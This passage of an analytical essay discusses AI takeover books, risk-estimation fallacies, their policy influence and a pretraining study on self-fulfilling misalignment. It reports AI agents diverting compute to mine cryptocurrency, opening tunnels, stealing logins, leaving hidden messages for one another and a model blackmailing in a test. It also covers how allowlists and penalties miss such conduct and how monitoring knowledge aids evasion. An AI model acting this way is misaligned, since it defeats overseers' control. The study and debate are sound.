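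ROME's behaviour is closer to what the books describe than most of what happened in the Hugging Face break-in, where agents stole logins mainly to do well on a test. ROME took computing power, used it to mine cryptocurrency, and gave itself a route to the outside. But these actions don't show why it did so. It might have planned to use the proceeds. It might also have imitated, with no further aim, the people who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, since the human writing it learned from contains plenty about them.

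An agent can also hoard resources without planning to. Thorstad describes one that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned, where trees were plentiful, to chop them down as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. Thorstad thinks a model trained on nearly all of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. But ROME is a language model, and its training still produced an agent that diverted chips to a use nobody wanted.

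None of these agents took resources on anything like the scale the books describe. This may be because their goals required only a little, or because they couldn't take more. The two explanations have very different implications for stronger systems.

Simple rules about what an agent may connect to would prevent only some of this behaviour. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* considers a list of permitted destinations. The list could have exposed ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the address, but not if it had typed a command directly into the system. It would also have missed the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in a software repository, because they had permission to use that repository.

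Engineers could instead penalise an agent whenever they catch it seeking power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that the penalties might teach the agent to seek power only where nobody is watching, because extra resources often help it earn its rewards.

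## What a story of catastrophe can and cannot prove

AI agents have broken out of test environments, copied themselves and diverted chips, but no agent has combined these steps in an attempt to take over anything. The books combine them in a story, which helps readers see how a catastrophe could happen but can also make it seem more likely than the argument alone would.

### Why detail persuades

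In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

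The probability of both events should be lower than the probability of a suspension alone, because every future that contains both events also contains a suspension. Rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman published a long series of examples of it in 1983.

People make the mistake more often when one event seems to explain the other. In one test, 58 per cent of students thought a man in a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age of a different man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students ranked a suspected criminal as more likely to have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than to have killed an employee at all.

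Takeover stories supply a cause or a motive at almost every step. The claim that an AI will give people cancer sounds absurd. It sounds more reasonable if the AI, like Sable, does it so that people will hand over more computers for finding cures, but adding this motive can only make the claim less probable.

The Istanbul result also has a more charitable explanation. No forecaster answered both questions, so those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger that the others had overlooked. If so, the estimate of 0.14 per cent was too low, and the extra detail partly corrected it. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

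The books can help readers in the same way. A reader who has never considered how a program without hands could hurt anyone may learn from Ord's page that it could pay or blackmail people to act for it. Learning this is a good reason to raise an estimate of the danger, but how smoothly the story reads is not a reason to raise it further.

### Steps and routes

Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

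0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about 33 per cent. Now suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance, and any one is enough. People escape only if all ten fail to happen, so the chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 per cent. Five likely steps therefore give a lower total than ten unlikely routes.

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each approach. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in 2021 by multiplying the chances of six conditions, all of which had to hold. Soares instead lists several conditions and treats any one of them as enough for disaster. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk by 2070 was at least 5 per cent, but thought it was much higher.

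The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the first approach in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five ways people might avoid catastrophe and multiplied together the chances that each would fail.

| How people might avoid catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to make it safe | 70% | 30% |
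| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% | 30% |
| People catch a dangerous AI and shut it down in time | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The product is 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog considers even that an insane risk, and he adds a separate 8 per cent for people misusing an AI that obeys them.

Harms, the MIRI researcher who had also answered Collier, objected that this was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who multiply the probabilities of many stages often forget that a failure at one stage should change their estimates for the next. They also overlook other routes to the same result and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

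Harms's first point can make a large difference. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped, so better methods are less likely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this lowers the third and fourth chances of success to 40 per cent each. The product then rises from 2.6 to 7.8 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he had already allowed for the earlier failures. Harms doubts that he allowed enough, but neither has data that could settle the disagreement.

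Dividing a risk into many parts can also exaggerate it. Harms gives the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, only because 99 per cent sounds cautious. Over a century, that implies a 63 per cent chance of extinction.

The calculation for ten routes has a similar weakness, because the routes may not be independent. If all ten require an AI to outwit alert opponents, and it can't, none of them will work. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, ten routes at 10 per cent each give a total chance of only 10 per cent. Likewise, the chance of completing five linked steps at 80 per cent each could be as high as 80 per cent, if the first step made the rest certain.

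The real structure is probably a mixture of alternative routes and shared conditions. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes alternatives for how an AI becomes dangerously capable, how it gains autonomy and when it turns against people, among other points. But most of the books' routes still require that somebody builds a very powerful AI and that its aims conflict with people's. If each of these two conditions has a 50 per cent chance, and ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of leading to disaster once both are met, the total chance of disaster is about 16 per cent. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance, the total is about 53 per cent.

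Removing one of the ten routes lowers the 16 per cent only to about 15. Biologists' doubts about Sable's virus are therefore a good objection to that story but a weak one to the book's thesis. Adding another ingenious route to disaster likewise does little to support the thesis. A much stronger objection would be to show that training reliably produces good aims.

### Yudkowsky's own warnings

Yudkowsky warned readers about both problems years before he and Soares wrote about Sable. His 2007 essay *Burdensome Details* explains the conjunction fallacy and argues that each added detail should make a claim feel less likely. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, from the same year, he complains that people respond to talk of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Writers invent events to make a good story, so those events are not a fair sample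 of what would happen in reality.

He repeated the warning about detail in a 2009 talk. The New Atlantis (2009) reported the talk and objected that "plausible" doesn't mean "probable", so people may find a detailed story more believable without misjudging its chances. But in some of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, people bet on sequences of dice rolls, so they didn't have to interpret the word "probable". Many still chose a longer sequence over a shorter one it contained, even when they could win a substantial sum.

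By Yudkowsky's own standard, the story of Sable is not evidence for his thesis. He and Soares decided that Sable would hide its mathematical ability and that Galvanic's alarm would stay silent, so readers can't infer from either event what a real AI or alarm would do. The story can show only that its steps are consistent with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge this when they call the story one of many possible examples.

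It is unclear how much such a warning helps. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students a correct and an incorrect argument about the dice, and 76 per cent recognised the correct one. A similar explanation worked much less well for a problem about Linda, whose personality made her sound like a feminist. People had rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A story about an AI with plans and secrets is more like the Linda problem than the dice problem.

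### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

Two months after the book came out, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by three founders of the AI company Mechanize, sharply criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for using parables in place of evidence. The book's chapter on why AIs would have alien aims spends about 800 words on a conversation between two extraterrestrials and more than 1,400 on Mink, but cites almost no research on real systems.

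The book's online supplement lists real cases, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, since Hitler was human, and that they are rare. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies with a stranger case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it. S.K. adds that human drives have led to genocide, so an AI that shared them would not necessarily be safe.

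The second reply is more important, because a powerful AI could be dangerous without being alien. But it changes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They claim that an AI's mature preferences are practically impossible to predict, which is harder to maintain if training on human writing tends to produce recognisably human faults.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares take an AI's bad behavior as support, and say that good behavior only shows that companies trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody would believe in the plot without specific evidence. Danaher had raised much the same problem about the treacherous turn.

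The comparison is only partly fair. People know from long experience that colleagues very rarely poison anyone, and nobody has spent months training the colleague to appear generous. An AI's friendly words are therefore weaker evidence than the colleague's cookies. Its conduct over millions of unsupervised tasks is better evidence, but mainly of how it behaves while it is too weak to take over.

S.K. relies on that last point, arguing that no existing AI could survive without people or defeat them, so the book's argument gives no reason to expect an attempt yet. The reply is sound, but it means that the absence of an attempt so far can't test the argument. The optimists have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to keep finding and fixing faults as AI grows stronger, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but nobody has yet tried this on a system that could win a conflict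 with humanity.

Barnett and colleagues think there will be a long middle period in which to learn. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. The incidents of 2026 arguably belong to the start of such a period, but these incidents don't clearly favour either side. Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward, among the realistic risks. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, but it also fits the book's account of a mind that engineers have trained to succeed.

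A better test would be whether such behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable, including when they don't suspect they are being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if it became rarer over several generations, and Barnett and colleagues should become less confident if each fix failed in the next, stronger model. The results for newer Claude models are encouraging but ambiguous, because those models suspected a test more often.

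A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that demanding observations misses the point, because some dangers would appear only in very capable systems. A logical argument can be a good reason for concern before anything has gone wrong. Engineers can calculate what load would make a bridge collapse without waiting for it to happen, but they rely on measurements of steel. Nobody has comparable measurements of how an AI's aims change as it becomes more intelligent.

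### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish, whose wins are easier to predict than its moves. The comparison is partly an answer to critics who demand to know exactly how an AI would win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's supplement, adds that a person who could predict every move would have to play at least as well as Stockfish.

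The comparison with chess is a good reply to one use of the conjunction fallacy. Any particular sequence of 40 moves is extremely improbable, but Stockfish can win in an enormous number of ways, so the forecast that it will win doesn't depend on any one of them. On this view, the story of Sable is like one possible game, and showing that the story is unlikely would not show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

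The forecast depends on what each player starts with. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested this by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He is a competent amateur, and the standard rating formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces.

| What Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A queen | He won 9 games out of 10 |
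| Two bishops | He won about half |
| A rook | He won about 2% |
| A knight | He lost every game he tried |

Stockfish was still far better at chess, but with an extra queen titotal could exchange pieces until skill hardly mattered. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a similar advantage, since they would control its electricity and computers and have the world's armies. Titotal adds that intelligence alone would be little defense against a missile heading for the building where the AI runs.

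Readers of his post objected that a superintelligence wouldn't let anybody discover it at that stage, because detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. Titotal acknowledges that the real world also offers secrets, new technology and human traitors, all of which favour the cleverer side. The experiment is also limited because Stockfish doesn't choose traps to suit a weak opponent, as a strong human player might.

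The experiment shows that "it is more intelligent, so it will win" is an incomplete argument, though not that people would win, since nobody knows what would count as a queen in a conflict with an AI. The argument leaves out whether the AI could hide until it has enough resources, which the takeover stories are meant to make believable. Yudkowsky and Soares can leave out the AI's exact moves, but they still need to explain how it gets past that early weakness.

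### Stories as a map

Stories can also help people plan without predicting anything. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses stories to answer the question "But how?". It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts every case by who, if anyone, intends to kill.

| Who intends to kill | The story in brief |
|---|---|
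| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over work and politics; solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Governments program drone fleets to strike back automatically, and a small border violation grows into world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases a deadly germ, planning to protect its staff with a secret vaccine |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse killing everyone in simulated worlds until their plan works |
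| An AI | A social media AI bribes an employee to steal a more general AI; the two win a war with human allies, and later use living things, including people, as raw material |

Critch and Tsimerman define the five categories so that they cover every possible case. Any killing is either intended or not, and if it is intended, somebody or something must intend it. The categories therefore don't show which case is most likely, and Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possibilities that people can avoid. The categories also leave out futures in which people lose their freedom but survive, such as the police state in *Life 3.0*.

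Most of the popular takeover stories belong in the last row, though the Busy Child could also fit the first, because it bears people no ill will. In the three middle rows, the intention to kill comes from people, and the machines largely do what they were set up to do. As with the Omega Team, solving misalignment would not be enough to prevent these catastrophes.

A policy meant to prevent one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, the blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting the most advanced models to governments or trusted parties would keep them from terrorists but concentrate power. Spreading AI widely would have the opposite effects. For this reason, Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends complementing forecasting by judging each policy against several plausible futures.

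But telling a catastrophe as a story can make some futures seem more likely than others. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people overrate the success of a plan, which follows a clear sequence of likely steps, compared with outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Stories about a scheming AI invite this error because the AI has a plan. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the usual discussion neglects another possibility, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. This slow breakdown would be hard to narrate because it has no plan, villain or moment of escape, but that doesn't make it less likely.

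### The end of the world as religion

Some critics see these stories as a form of religion. In Khatchadourian's (2015) *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier said that the debate was really about "people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition", though it appeared to be about technology. He said these people dramatised their beliefs with a story about the end of days.

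In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect it to end soon and look forward to a perfect one, where they will have new bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil replace the new bodies with minds copied into machines.

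The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied religious language and ideas in how people talk about AI. She has written about people who say online that an algorithm has "blessed" them. She has also compared Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God, with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who did not help to create it.

Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book offers those who believe its warning a chance to prevent the disaster, but no paradise. Other parts of the likeness also extend to the warning books. Khatchadourian found that people at Bostrom's institute felt a few technically minded people, working in obscurity, might save the world. He also saw a longing for immortality throughout Bostrom's work, and Bostrom's more recent paper on when to launch a superintelligence gives great weight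 to curing ageing.

This history helps explain why the stories feel familiar, why they mix hope with terror, and why some readers respond with something like religious conversion. It also gives readers a reason to distrust that response. If people would find stories of an AI apocalypse compelling whether or not AI was dangerous, then finding them compelling is very weak evidence of danger.

It is equally weak evidence of safety. Lanier's remark is about why people hold a belief, and people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Critics of the belief, including company founders whose work would deserve condemnation if it were true, can also be right for bad reasons. To judge whether an AI would resist being switched off, or whether people could stop it, readers still need to examine the systems and the arguments.

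Barnett and colleagues make a different religious comparison, which does affect how much anyone should believe the book. They call its approach "more theology than science" because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about beings that don't exist, in ways nobody can test. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, although it is also wrong, because it starts from things people observe. Their criticism doesn't depend on any resemblance between the book and the Book of Revelation. It would no longer be convincing if Yudkowsky and Soares made clear predictions about AI systems that do exist.

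Bostrom's institute had a room named after Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who persuaded his submarine's captain to call off a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis. By then, people had been using the language of Armageddon for years to describe the real danger from nuclear weapons.

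## The effects of the books on readers, companies and AI systems

The stories in these books can change what people do even when they are weak evidence, but their effects are hard to trace. Many of the people who praised the books were already worried about AI, and AI improved greatly while the books were on sale. The best evidence of influence is a reader who credits a book or works with its author. A law that merely resembles an author's advice could have come from somewhere else.

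### The founders

In August 2014, a month after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it the following March, during a visit to China. By late 2015, Khatchadourian found, the leaders of Silicon Valley treated Bostrom as a sage, and he was travelling nearly every month to give talks at places such as Google's headquarters. Many AI researchers were less impressed than these potential funders. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

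Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in early 2015 that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. That December he and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that aimed to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

A warning about superintelligence can encourage people to build it. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might bring a decisive strategic advantage. Readers who believe him have a reason to stop everyone from building one, but if they think nobody can be stopped, they have a reason to build it first or to fund someone trustworthy to do so. The Omega Team in *Life 3.0* reasons this way.

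In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping the British laboratory DeepMind raise money, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. yomoyomo quotes a similar description of Yudkowsky as the "third man" who, with Altman and the investor Peter Thiel, prepared the AI revolution. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic. He was also describing Yudkowsky's earlier work, since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out two years later.

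Some of the investment in AI came too early for *Superintelligence* to explain it. DeepMind started in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, months before the book came out. Companies already had good commercial reasons to invest, because neural networks had begun to recognise images and speech much better than older software. Some of the money the warnings attracted went to safety instead, including $10 million that Musk gave Tegmark's institute in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. The book probably had more effect on who joined the race to build advanced AI, and how they explained their reasons, than on whether there was a race, but there is no way to test this.

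### The 2025 book and the call for a ban

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a documented influence on one American bill. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026. His office's page on his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, uses the book's title to summarise the risk and states that Soares was consulted on the text.

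The bill would do much less than Soares and Yudkowsky want. It would fund research and set up a programme at the federal standards agency, NIST, to monitor AI systems for goals of their own, self-preservation and self-replication. On his page, Sherman suggests spending "a few million" dollars and considers any future pause in AI research unlikely. He had given a speech about machines more intelligent than people in 2007, so his interest predates the book, which gave him something to hold up and an author to consult.

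MIRI reported in a fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI had an obvious interest in reporting this, but it also said that it was not yet clear how much action would follow.

The book's effect on Senator Bernie Sanders is less certain, because he had told an interviewer in July 2025, two months before it came out, that very knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI. In March 2026 he posted a video of his conversation in Berkeley with Yudkowsky, Soares, Kokotajlo and others. When Sanders asked whether things were getting out of control, Soares answered that they were heading that way. According to MIRI (2026), a two-minute extract went viral.

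Tegmark appeared at Sanders's panel at the Capitol in April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that he put the risk of civilisation collapsing from unregulated AI at probably a lot more than 20 per cent. He also told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and see whether the smartest species was in the cages, a version of Russell's gorilla problem.

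On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

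MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. According to a summary, the bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is broader than the bill's name suggests and would include what most of these books call AGI.

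The bill's resemblance to the book's advice doesn't show that the advice led to it. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the 2026 incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. In CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*, he said that Congress should listen to the people who had developed the technology, a description that fits company staff better than it fits Yudkowsky. Even MIRI, which has an interest in crediting its own book, links the start of a worldwide debate to those incidents, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and calls from company heads for a slowdown. The conversation in Berkeley probably had some effect on Sanders, but how much of that effect was due to the book is unknown.

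Some on the left criticized his new interest. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the April panel as the latest step in a "descent into doomerism".

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics of these books object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's "wonderful stories" make the subject very easy to talk about, but this doesn't mean the greatest risk is there.

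In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

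Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not vary by topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

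Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

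In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

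The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people worry less about AI's other risks. They are weaker evidence about the books, which take hours to read and argue for a view of what matters most. They also don't address distraction among politicians, editors and donors, who have limited time and money and must sometimes choose between issues. For example, a senator who worries about both deepfakes and extinction may have time to hold a hearing on only one of them.

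### Whether books, talks and videos change minds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the only one of these studies tied directly to a book. It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin is a Harvard physicist, and Soares co-wrote the book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

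The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Estimates shifted most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

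The Harvard audience was far from typical. Its median answer was about 50 per cent before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who were asked a very similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent. The Harvard survey had no comparison group, and although it was anonymous, some people may have given the answer they thought Soares wanted. Nobody followed up to see whether the change in answers lasted.

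Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their answers, especially newcomers to the subject, and interpreted this as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally be the effect of hearing one persuasive speaker. Someone who knew little about the subject an hour earlier should perhaps be more worried after hearing a good argument, but has less reason to be sure.

Essays have had a similar effect. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports an older experiment on the blog's readers, in which people who read essays on AI risk became more concerned by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. That shift, the one at Harvard and the one Hoes and Gilardi found are each about 6 or 7 per cent of the length of the scale. The scales measure different things, but all three results suggest that a single exposure changes people's views slightly.

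Worrying about a risk is also different from acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make Americans sign a petition or contact a politician. They are campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand rules. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

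Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that the public may notice a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and then dismiss it. They suspect that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because people are bad at imagining exponential growth. Warnings of extinction came last of the six themes in their test, which suggests that a campaigner who can use only one theme should choose another. But the test can't show that these warnings have no effect, since one theme would come last even if all six worked.

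*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that the 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, or roughly nine and a half minutes a view. By April 2026, some people in AI safety were sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers such as the author Hank Green, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The viewing figures don't show whether viewers took the story seriously, and many may have enjoyed it as they would a disaster film.

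### Whether the stories shape the machines

The books may also influence AI systems. A company first trains a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the web, which contains excerpts from these books, reviews, arguments about them and retellings of their plots. In later stages, known as post-training, engineers teach the model to behave as a helpful assistant. When someone tells the model that it is an AI assistant, its predictions about what an AI assistant does may draw on text in which AIs deceive their makers and take over the world. If this leads the model to behave like those AIs, researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

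Anthropic has reported a similar effect from research transcripts rather than a popular book. In 2025 it said that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes responded as though it were inside the fictional setting of one of the company's experiments on deceptive AI, because about 150,000 transcripts of the experiment had got into its training data. The company trained the behaviour out.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of the idea. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including evil machines from fiction such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus many documents about AIs, which showed them behaving badly for the third model and well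 for the fourth. These added documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

Other AI models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in all, in the form of research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries. Because the added text was synthetic, the study doesn't measure the effect of any of the books.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. One question comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The model must choose between building a successor that follows the developers' goals and one that secretly follows the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad action.

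| Text about AI in training | Score on questions from articles | Score on questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

For each article question, thousands of the added documents described similar situations, so a model might have done well on these questions by learning the answers. There were no such documents for the textbook questions, so the model had to apply what it had learned to new situations. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions is therefore the more impressive result.

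The documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, raising the score by 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the good action, which the extra text removed.

The filtered model is the best evidence that real writing about AI does some harm, since removing that writing lowered both scores. But the filter removed more than 9 per cent of the pretraining text, including a lot that was unrelated to takeovers, so the result can't be attributed to warnings, let alone to a few books. A book of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens, so the 5 billion tokens of text about bad behaviour that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining equal about 40,000 such books. If the books have an effect on this scale, it must come mainly from the much larger amount of writing they inspired.

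Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on stories of good behaviour kept its early advantage. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it scored 9 per cent, while the ordinary model scored 34 per cent.

The model that had read about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But the timing seems to matter, because some of the harm survived post-training in other versions of the experiment where they added the bad examples later.

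The models were small, answered one question at a time, and were post-trained without the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. Choosing the right answer is also much easier than doing the right thing over a long task, as Mythos 5 showed. A model that has read many stories about well-behaved AIs may have become better behaved, or it may only have learned what people expect a well-behaved AI to say.

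### Whether to filter the text

One response would be to remove stories of AI takeover from training data. Filtering lowered the misalignment scores, and it might be especially useful for some technical writing. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's chain of thought, which a model could use to work out when somebody is reading its reasoning.

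Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably never learned about the problem at all, because its training data contained almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. They cite similar findings that models trained on some offensive language learn to recognise it and end up safer. They suggest that developers add good examples, put existing stories of misalignment into a better context and filter out only the most harmful material.

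A company can filter a book out of its training data, but it can't easily find every review, joke and forum post that repeats the plot. An AI agent with web access can also look the book up later.

Adding examples is easier. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1 per cent of training, the score after post-training was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when they added them throughout. Adding examples also lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, which a company in a close race might notice.

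Many of the good examples are about an AI that could deceive its makers or resist being shut down, considers it, and decides against it. Developers can produce millions of these without asking anyone to stop writing about AIs that do deceive or resist. So authors have little reason yet to keep quiet for fear of influencing AI systems, provided that companies add the good examples.
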